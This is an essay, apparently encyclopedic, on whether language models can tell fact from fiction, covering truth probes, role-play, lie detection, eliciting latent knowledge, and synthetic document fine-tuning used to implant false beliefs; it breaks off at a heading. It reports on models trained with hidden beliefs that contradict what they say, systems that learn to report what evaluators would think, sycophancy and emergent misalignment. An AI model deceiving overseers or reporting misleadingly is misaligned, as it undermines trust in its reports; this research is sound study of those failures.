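# Whether computers can tell fact from fiction, and whether a lack of emotion explains their failures

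## What it means for a machine to tell fact from fiction

Telling fact from fiction means distinguishing what is true from what someone has made up, and speaking and acting accordingly. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the phrase mostly concerns language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks learn to predict text, then usually undergo further training to answer questions and follow instructions. People often say that such systems cannot tell fact from fiction, and some explain this by saying that computers feel nothing. These are separate claims, because a machine could tell fact from fiction well without feeling anything, or do it badly for reasons unrelated to feeling.

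Fiction is content that an author presents for readers to imagine, not as a report of how things are. Whether a text is true does not determine whether it is fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) notes that a physics textbook with mistakes is still not fiction, and that a historical novel that happened to get every event right would still be a novel. Fiction also differs from lying, because a liar presents as true what he believes is false. Style cannot settle whether a text is fiction, because writers of non-fiction can copy any feature that seems to mark a story. In 1980 the Washington Post printed "Jimmy's World", a news article that its author, Janet Cooke, had largely made up. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Many philosophers therefore define fiction by what the author wants readers to do with the text, or by what readers are supposed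 to do with it. Human and machine readers have to infer either one from clues, because neither appears on the page.

### Four abilities and one address

"Telling fact from fiction" covers four abilities: representing whether a statement is true, recognising that a text is fiction, knowing how reliable one's own answer is, and asserting something sincerely. Responding to the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" uses all four.

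The sentence "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is false of the real world but true in the stories. There was no such detective, and when Arthur Conan Doyle published the stories, the numbers on Baker Street did not go as high as 221. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that people who accept the sentence hear it as short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street", which is true without qualification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that something is true in a story if it would have been true had someone told the story as known fact, with everything else as close as possible to the real world or to what the author's community openly believed. On this account, Holmes has a liver in the stories, though no story mentions it. Woods (2018), in *Truth in fiction*, rejects the idea that the sentence has a hidden prefix such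 as "In the Holmes stories" and argues that it is both true and false.

The disagreement affects how researchers score machines. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about fictional places as "neither true nor false", while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes truth about the world from truth relative to a context, which may be fictional. A system that marks the Baker Street sentence "true" is wrong if the sentence is judged against the world, but right if it is judged against the stories. On any of these views, telling fact from fiction requires a system to hold both answers and not confuse them.

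Recognising fiction is a further step, because a system might hold both answers and still mistake a page of Dr Watson's narration for a memoir. According to one account from cognitive psychology, people avoid this error by keeping a model of the pretended world separate from their model of reality and stopping the pretended one from steering their actions. A reader can reason about Holmes's lodgings without going there to hire him. Present language models pass a simple version of this test for single names. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B the words "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", with many different names in place of Hogwarts, and measured how much probability it put on "real". They subtracted the average for 24 fictional entities from the average for 24 real ones, so that 1 means perfect separation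 and 0 means none. The separation was high, and it remained high for both famous fiction and freshly invented names in a copy of the model that they had trained to go along with false statements in its prompt. However, a system reading an unlabelled page of prose would not be given a name to judge or told that it might be fictional, as the model was here.

Suppose the next question is which story first gives Sherlock Holmes's address. The answer is *A Study in Scarlet*, from 1887, but a system answers *The Sign of the Four* with 95% confidence. Its error is misplaced confidence in its memory, not confusion between the stories and the world. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Among all the answers it gives with confidence *c*, a fraction *c* should be correct, or P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*. A system that gets 60% of questions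 right and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but gives no hint of which answers to distrust. A useful system also varies its confidence with the question and abstains, or declines to answer, when it lacks the answer. Researchers use the term hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An invented Holmes case, complete with a date of publication, is a hallucination if the user asked about Conan Doyle's works, but not if the user asked for a new Holmes story.

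That last contrast involves assertion, the speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. An actor playing Watson can say the Baker Street sentence on stage without asserting anything, but a tour guide who tells visitors that Holmes really rented the rooms asserts a falsehood. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if everything it states is true, undeluded if everything it believes is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard because an inspector can check it without first deciding what it would mean for a machine to believe something.

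Somebody has to decide which of an assistant's outputs count as statements, and an assistant cannot avoid the problem by producing only true sentences, because users also ask for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) sorted 573,453 English conversations between real users and a chatbot and found that 195,271 of them, or 34%, asked for fiction. The study defined fiction broadly, including speculative scenarios and alternate histories, but even if the share were much smaller, an assistant would have to move between telling stories and stating facts, and make clear which it is doing. Philosophers disagree about whether anything a machine outputs counts as assertion.

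A system can fail at any one of these and succeed at the rest. If an assistant tells a user that Holmes was a real tenant of Baker Street, the cause may be a missing fact, a story it treated as a factual record, or an overconfident guess. The cause may also be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, in which case the model may represent the truth correctly. These causes need different remedies, even though they produce the same wrong sentence.

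### How a language model is made

A language model first learns to predict text. A developer gathers a very large collection of documents and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and forum conversations among these documents. The model reads the opening of a document and gives each possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the total of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole collection.

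*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how one family of models was built. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the training data, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Novels are not listed separately, so any fiction in the data came from the other sources. Some developers have added novels in bulk. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a journalist's count of roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA, about a third of them fiction.

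Such a mixture gives a predictor a reason to track what kind of text it is reading. Roland and So show how much the kinds differ. They trained two copies of BERT, an early language model that guesses hidden words from the words on both sides, on two billion words each. One copy saw only Wikipedia; the other saw Wikipedia and novels in a ratio of three to one. On novels that neither had seen, the Wikipedia-only copy guessed 54% of hidden words and the mixed copy 66%. On unseen Wikipedia articles the order reversed, 65% against 63%. Expectations that suit an encyclopedia serve badly in a romance. An ideal predictor of mixed text would therefore weigh the kinds against each other as it reads:

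p(next token | text) = Σₖ p(kind *k* | text) × p(next token | text, kind *k*)

After the words "Holmes lived at", a detective story continues with the address. A history of the street might go on to explain that no such house existed. A machine that is better at guessing the kind of text will, on average, be better at guessing the next word.

The same reasoning applies to speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that inferring who is speaking makes text easier to predict, because a person's traits and values persist from document to document. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some direct evidence that networks learn to do this without being taught. It found that patterns corresponding to character traits appear very early in training in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

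Others doubt that plain prediction does enough of this. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) object that training treats a joke about Apple's Tim Cook ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") as equivalent to his biography. They put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. A model trained this way matched an ordinary one on standard tests with 33% less data. It also got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the address of a trivia site came before the question, but 53.6% when the address was that of the message board 4chan. So the model's accuracy depended partly on what sort of document it was continuing, not only on what it had learned.

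Later results are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) confirmed the benefit of web addresses but found that labels for topic, format and quality did not noticeably change the speed of training. One explanation is that models can already infer those things from the text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels could do harm, because models that had relied on them became worse at inferring the hidden character of a text from a short sample.

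None of this directly rewards a model for truth. The training score depends on which word came next, so if a forum post continues with a false claim, the model does best by predicting that claim. Evans and colleagues therefore list imitating web text among the techniques that may lead to untruthful AI, and they give the example of GPT-3 repeating that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The indirect reward for truth is still considerable, because wherever writers mostly get things right, a model has to get things right to predict them well. For example, Marks and colleagues note that a model must be able to multiply to continue "What is 347 × 28?" as a worked solution would.

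Accuracy becomes an explicit target only later, when the developer turns the predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps. They trained the model to imitate sample answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained it with rewards on practice tasks. Developers generally reward helpful, accurate answers and penalize inaccurate ones, but the reward depends on what the grader judges to be accurate. Although a program can check a sum, nobody can check every claim in an open-ended conversation. A scheme that gives no credit for "I don't know" also encourages guessing.

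### What "emotion" might mean

People who say that a machine fails because it has no emotions may mean any of several things by "emotions". An emotion in the strict sense, such as fear or pity, is usually about something and inclines a person to act. A bodily feeling, such as nausea or a racing heart, need not be about anything. Affect covers emotions, moods and bodily feelings of good or bad. Epistemic feelings, such as certainty, doubt or the sense of having a name on the tip of the tongue, concern one's own knowledge. They can occur without emotion, as when someone feels sure of a street number.

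Two other candidates, having something at stake and having a body, are not feelings. Having something at stake means that things can go better or worse for you, as they can for a company, which feels nothing but can go bankrupt. The complaint that a computer loses nothing by being wrong is about stakes. Having a body means being able to move about and bump into things, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. A robot with cameras might therefore answer the complaint that a computer has never stubbed its toe on a real chair, but it would not settle any question about feeling.

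A functional emotion in a language model is an internal state that shapes the model's behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. Having one is different from expressing emotion or detecting it in text. Marks and colleagues report that assistants often express frustration or distress, although as far as they know nothing in the training of Anthropic's Claude models directly encourages it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode the emotional content of a text equally well before and after assistant training. This is evidence about detecting emotion and leaves open whether models have functional emotions.

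### Three strengths of the claim about emotion

The strongest form of the claim is that emotion, or feeling more broadly, is part of what belief is. David Hume held a theory of this kind. If it is right, a machine without feelings believes nothing, however well it performs, and so cannot sincerely assert anything. High test scores are no evidence against this view, but cases in which people plainly believe something and feel nothing about it would be, as would a good account of belief that leaves feeling out. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to have a certain representation, or a set of dispositions to act and infer. If either account covers everything that belief does, there is no need to add feeling to it. A defender can always reply that a system without feelings has only a substitute for belief. But if that substitute could sort fact from fiction perfectly, the lack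 of real belief cannot explain why actual machines sort badly.

A weaker version of the claim is that emotion is a practical means of telling real from unreal. Perhaps real things feel real, and doubt warns people off a bad answer. If so, people whose emotions are impaired should be worse at telling the two apart. People with dulled emotions who do this as well as anyone else would count against the claim, and so would a machine without feelings that did the same. Good performance by a language model is not quite enough, since a functional emotion might be responsible for it. A better test is to change the emotion-like state and see whether accuracy changes. Another difficulty is that readers pity Anna Karenina while knowing that she never existed, so a strong emotion cannot by itself be the sign that something is real. Defenders would have to point to a more specific feeling, probably an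 epistemic one.

The third version is that a system without emotion has no motive to check its sources or admit ignorance, because nothing matters to it, including the truth. This fits how training works better than the other two versions do, since training on prediction rewards the likely word over the true one. But a system that checks, corrects itself and abstains because training rewarded those habits would be a counterexample. Evidence that strong feeling makes people or models less accurate would also count against the simple version, since a motive can lead away from the truth as easily as towards it. The best test is a case where no one is grading the answers and a false answer would be better received than a true one. If a system without feelings still kept to the truth there, it would show that training can supply the motive.

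## Measurements of truth and fiction inside language models

A model's answers are an unreliable guide to what it represents, because the same wrong sentence can have several causes. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the numbers inside the network. Their main tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property of a text, such as whether it is true, from those numbers.

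### How a truth probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" from "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". She runs several hundred such sentences through the model, one at a time. For each sentence she records the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation, usually at the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives her a list of several thousand numbers, *h*, which she labels 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. She then fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

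p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Only the probe learns anything here; the model stays as it was. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. This is what researchers mean by a "truth direction": the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe classes the sentence as true.

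Fitting a probe proves little by itself, because with thousands of activations to weight and only hundreds of sentences, some set of weights will almost always separate the true sentences from the false ones. The researcher therefore tests the probe on new sentences, and then on other topics, since a probe fitted to sentences about cities might have picked up something peculiar to geography. Negated sentences are a harder test. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but a probe that merely detects familiar pairings will classify it as true, because Paris and France often appear together. Finally, the researcher checks whether the direction affects the model's answers by adding *w* to the activations while the model processes a false sentence, or subtracting it during a true one. If the answers do not change, the probe may have found information that plays no part in them.

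Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran all of these tests on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Their preferred probe needed no fitting, because *w* was just the average activations of the true sentences minus the average of the false ones. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), probes built only from comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Probes transferred less well in the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. Its activations grouped the number sentences by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

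Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. They trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on topics where true statements were also the likely ones, but worse than chance on some topics where they were not. So the models' activations contained some information about truth beyond how likely the words were.

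For the last test, they asked the models to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the activations along a direction taken from sentences about cities. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change from true to false, so a direction learned from cities changed how the model labeled statements about vocabulary. However, the direction taken from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54. The true statements about Spanish words were almost always the likely ones too, so the test could not separate truth from likelihood well.

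### Probing without labels

A probe of this kind depends on labels that people supply, and people make mistakes. A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-no question they wrote two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They subtracted the average activations of each group, since otherwise the probe might only read the last word. Then they searched for weights that made this quantity small:

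[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The formula doesn't include which answers are right, so the method only sorts answers into two groups. Burns and colleagues scored it by labeling the groups "true" and "false" in whichever order gave the higher accuracy.

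On ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% correct, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it reduced the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the bad examples had made the model's answers worse without making the right ones harder to find in its activations.

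A network that learns only to predict text may develop a truth signal because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Tracking how reliable the text has been so far therefore helps it predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized models, though the results do not rule out other ways a truth signal can arise.

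### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

Besides true and false statements, such as those about capital cities, a model that helps write stories has to handle events that could never happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" nonsensical. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the activations for one category from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They tested the directions from one collection of sentences on three others, using eleven models from four families.

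In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted events at least as well as the probability of the whole sentence did. They were clearly better on sentences designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, but "microscope" fits the topic. Replacing it with "traveller" makes the event possible, though the word is out of place. Sentence probability tended to be higher for the microscope version, but the directions usually ranked the two events correctly. Results were mixed in smaller models.

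The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order as models grew, as training went on, and from earlier layers to later ones. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable events from improbable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones. Young children also find that last distinction difficult.

Lepori and colleagues then compared the directions with the judgments of people, who do not always agree with experts or each other. They fitted a formula that predicted people's judgments from a sentence's position along three of the directions, and tested it on sentences not used to fit it. In the study, 100% of people said someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% said five days was possible, and 5% said five years was. With activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the formula predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. A similar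 formula based on sentence probability predicted about 60% for all three.

Some evidence suggests that models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues pushed a smaller Gemma model towards "impossible", its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" to "song" and "video game". Pushing it towards nonsense produced "smile". They call this evidence preliminary, and the method was less reliable with a Llama model, which still wrote about people hitting balls with bats when pushed towards "impossible".

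This measures plausibility, which is only loosely related to whether something is fact or fiction. Most events in a realistic novel are probable, and newspapers print stories because something improbable happened. A direction for impossible events could help a model recognize a story about a dragon as fiction, but not one about a detective renting rooms in Baker Street, since that is possible.

### True, false and neither

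The Baker Street sentence is also awkward for an ordinary truth probe, which can only classify statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a basic fault. If a model has never encountered a place, its activations may support neither a statement about the place nor the statement's negation, but the probe must still choose one. They also object that the labels record what researchers know. Researchers can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model that has never encountered the name may not represent the claim as either true or false. Most probes also read only the last token, although the word that makes a sentence true or false may come earlier.

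Their own probe examines every token, has separate detectors for true, false and neither, and estimates the uncertainty of each classification. They tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently classed such statements as true or false, even when they could leave them unclassified. The three-way probe made fewer errors and transferred better from one subject to another.

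It also suggested that truth and falsehood lie along two largely separate directions, rather than at opposite ends of one line. The "true" and "false" directions scored 1.93 on a measure of how many dimensions they span together, which has a maximum of 2 and would be close to 1 if they were opposites. Pushing activations along the new "true" direction also had a larger specific effect on correct answers than pushing along an average-difference direction like that of Marks and Tegmark (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised scale).

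The "neither" signal is harder to interpret because every statement in that group used names that exist nowhere, in fact or in fiction, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also co-wrote, added statements from well-known fiction. One puts Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. The paper also used statements with made-up names, such as one that puts the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates.

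The researchers placed 100 such statements before a question about a real fact, and asked 21 models whether the fact was true, false or neither. They measured the share of facts that a model accepted without the statements but not with them. For cities, a typical model dropped just over half of the facts after statements about invented places. It dropped 27% after statements about famous fictional places such as Bikini Bottom, or 17% if all the statements were correct within their stories. Statements about word meanings gave a similar pattern. Known fiction therefore changed the models' answers less than unknown names did, which would make sense if the models had learned to keep it apart from geography, but a 17% loss is still a considerable failure.

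The same study also tested probes, refitting them with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The losses were below 2% for cities and below 8% for word meanings. The prompting test has the model read the hundred statements, whereas the probe test keeps the activations the same and changes only the labels, so comparing the two can't establish that the models' representations stay steady while their answers change. The low losses show that a probe can still easily pick out real facts when it has to count statements about Bikini Bottom as true. To learn whether the representations change, researchers have to measure them while the model is responding as if the fiction were true.

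### What role-play changes

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used fifteen characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which many physicists of Darwin's day believed. They matched these with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, its representation of the aether statement should move towards "true", while those of the matched falsehoods should not.

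They tried four ways of producing a character. The simplest was to tell the model to be Darwin. The second was to give it up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named him. The third was to fine-tune it, or train it further, on 300 answers in his voice. The most thorough, which they call Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit that account, and then trains the model on the character's descriptions of himself.

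For comparison, they used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They scored statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, they fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour. They made it assert a falsehood, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows their results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

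| Training | Movement of falsehoods towards "true" | Stands by the falsehood | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play instructions, biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning mostly left the truth signal in place. Under the instruction, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but the character's mistaken beliefs still scored close to other falsehoods. When challenged, the models fine-tuned to play figures such as Darwin and Curie usually gave up those beliefs, often while staying in character. They defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time in 65% of cases.

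Under a persona, the truth probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, but least for statements the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the probe was only detecting what the character would say. A separate probe could distinguish falsehoods the character would accept from those he would reject with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The activations therefore represented what Darwin would have endorsed separately from what is true. A system needs the same separation to handle statements about Sherlock Holmes's address.

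Open Character Training began to weaken this, with a shift of 0.12 at one layer of the Llama model, 0.20 at a deeper layer, and about 0.09 in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. The character-trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. The next section describes other kinds of training that can deliberately implant false beliefs.

The shift of 0.28 for emergent misalignment is an average for only two groups of statements, those that deny historical atrocities and those that praise the people responsible. Ordinary factual falsehoods shifted by only 0.01 in the same model. In behavioural tests, however, the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in all thirteen groups, including ordinary facts. Some of this seems to be a general tendency to stick to a claim when challenged, which does not necessarily mean that the model represents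 the claim as true.

### What else a probe might be reading

All of these results depend on the probes detecting truth itself, not something that usually accompanies it. Marks and Tegmark cite 2023 work by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that one set of truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The label-free method of Burns and colleagues had similar trouble. A probe that calls both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true has presumably learned that Paris is associated with France.

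One remedy is to include negated sentences when fitting the probe, which improved Marks and Tegmark's probes, mainly on other negated sentences. This fixes a known fault, but others may remain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that two-way probes, including one built on Marks and Tegmark's method, transferred poorly across their three subjects. Formatting alone can also affect a probe's performance. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe on plain sentences and then tested it on similar sentences presented as chat messages. At some middle layers of Llama its performance fell to chance, but at a deeper layer it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. They used the deeper layer to compare the different kinds of role-play.

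It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks common opinion than that it tracks plausibility. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The role-play data help a little. Before any role-play, the probe scored superseded beliefs about as low as other falsehoods, so it was not tracking what people used to think. But Sturgeon and colleagues defined truth by the modern consensus, so a probe that tracked present-day expert opinion would have scored just as well. To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers would need statements on which they know that the experts are wrong and the model is right.

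A lie detector has to work when a model represents one thing and says another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two probes on activations, a method that used the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Both probes and the probability method did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, but partly because Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

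### The limits of training a model to report what it knows

If a model's representations are hard to read, developers might instead train the model to report them. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad way of doing this cannot guarantee success.

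Friedl and colleagues' main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the report. Nobody recorded whether the sun was shining, so they cannot check answers about sunshine this way, although the system may be able to infer it. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honest answers from truthful ones, as Evans and colleagues do. An honest answer here is the system's own best guess, the value *y* with the highest P_A(Y = y | observations), where P_A is the probability in the system's model of the world.

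In another of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system learns to predict the labels. Suppose every training label is right. A system that reports whether the code is correct earns full reward, but so does one that reports what the engineer would think of it. Training based only on the answers cannot distinguish between them. When the code later contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first system reports them and the second says the code is fine.

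The theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator, because that earns the most reward.

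The proof assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of them, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. It defines a "capable" system as one that would act optimally for its goal under any change to the environment, which no real system does. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that answers affect nothing except the reward, and that the best policy depends on the circumstances. Some of these assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is in practice. For example, real systems may not share our concepts, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

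One reply is that the main theorem shows only that dishonest training outcomes are possible, without giving their probability. Real training methods also find some solutions more easily than others, and the honest solution might be the easier one to find. That hope is reasonable, but it needs evidence.

A more promising reply is that the theorem covers methods that depend only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training, and a truth probe could supply that feedback. But people fit and check probes on statements whose truth they already know. If truth and human judgment agree on every labelled example, a probe may have learned to detect either one. Dropping the labels, as Burns and colleagues did, does not fully solve this problem, because a consistent person's opinions also satisfy the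 rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Researchers can reduce the problem by combining methods that fail for different reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe's score for each of 1,800 mistaken beliefs with how the fine-tuned model responded when challenged on it. The model defended about 7% of the low-scoring statements and 27% of the high-scoring ones. The link is weak, but a probe that had picked up an irrelevant feature of the sentences would probably not have predicted the model's behaviour at all.

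### From information to belief

Language models' activations carry information about whether simple statements are true, whether events are possible and what a character would say, and they sometimes contain the right answer when the model's output is wrong. The popular complaint that computers can't tell fact from fiction is therefore too simple a description of these models. The evidence that models use this information is weaker. It comes mostly from experiments that push activations beyond their normal range, on short sentences in open models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

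A system can separate fact from fiction without believing anything, as a library catalogue does when it lists novels apart from histories. Language models do much more with their information than a catalogue does. They draw inferences from it, and some defend it when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" for the combination of probe scores and such behaviour, and say explicitly that they do not mean that a model literally has beliefs. Whether the combination is enough for literal belief depends on whether belief is a representation, a set of dispositions or a feeling, and measuring activations cannot settle that.

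## What models learn from text labelled false or fictional

Asking a model to play Darwin rarely changed what it represented as true, but training it on documents that take a false claim for granted can. Researchers often use this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to make a model accept a false claim. A language model writes thousands of these documents, and the researchers train the target model to predict them, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. They do this mostly for safety research, for example to see how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. The method can also show what a model learns from false text in its training data, and whether labelling the text as false or fictional helps.

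### How researchers implant a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F; the usual temperature is about 350°F. They started with a description of several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for specific documents, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

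A model could learn to repeat a sentence about cakes without connecting it to anything else. To check for this, researchers set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In one test, they also challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model generate arguments against the claim for four turns.

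The trained models mostly used the claims and defended them, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Slocum and colleagues also put the claims in a persuasive prompt, without training, and the prompted models used them in their work too but often gave them up when challenged. More time to think did not help the trained models much. One that had learned the cake claim noted that 350°F was common advice but recommended 450°F. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, although a stricter probe could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from real knowledge.

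The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text containing it. It is hard to say whether that model believes the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. In these experiments, "belief" means that a model's answers fit the claim.

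### Credible sources and clear warnings

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models in training give more weight to claims from respected sources, as people usually do. They edited the training documents without changing the claims, crediting them to real and respected people and institutions in one version, to invented ones in another, and to nobody in particular in a third. The model believed the claims equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce belief on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text, so the reason is unclear.

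Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more. They didn't have to look real, since the original Llama model rated many of them as obviously machine-written but still treated their claims as true after training.

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. Another version called each text a "fake document from Makebelievistan", and a third listed the parts that were untrue. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the most far-fetched claims and had little or no effect on the rest. Yet when the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily found the warning and classified the document as false.

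### Negation Neglect

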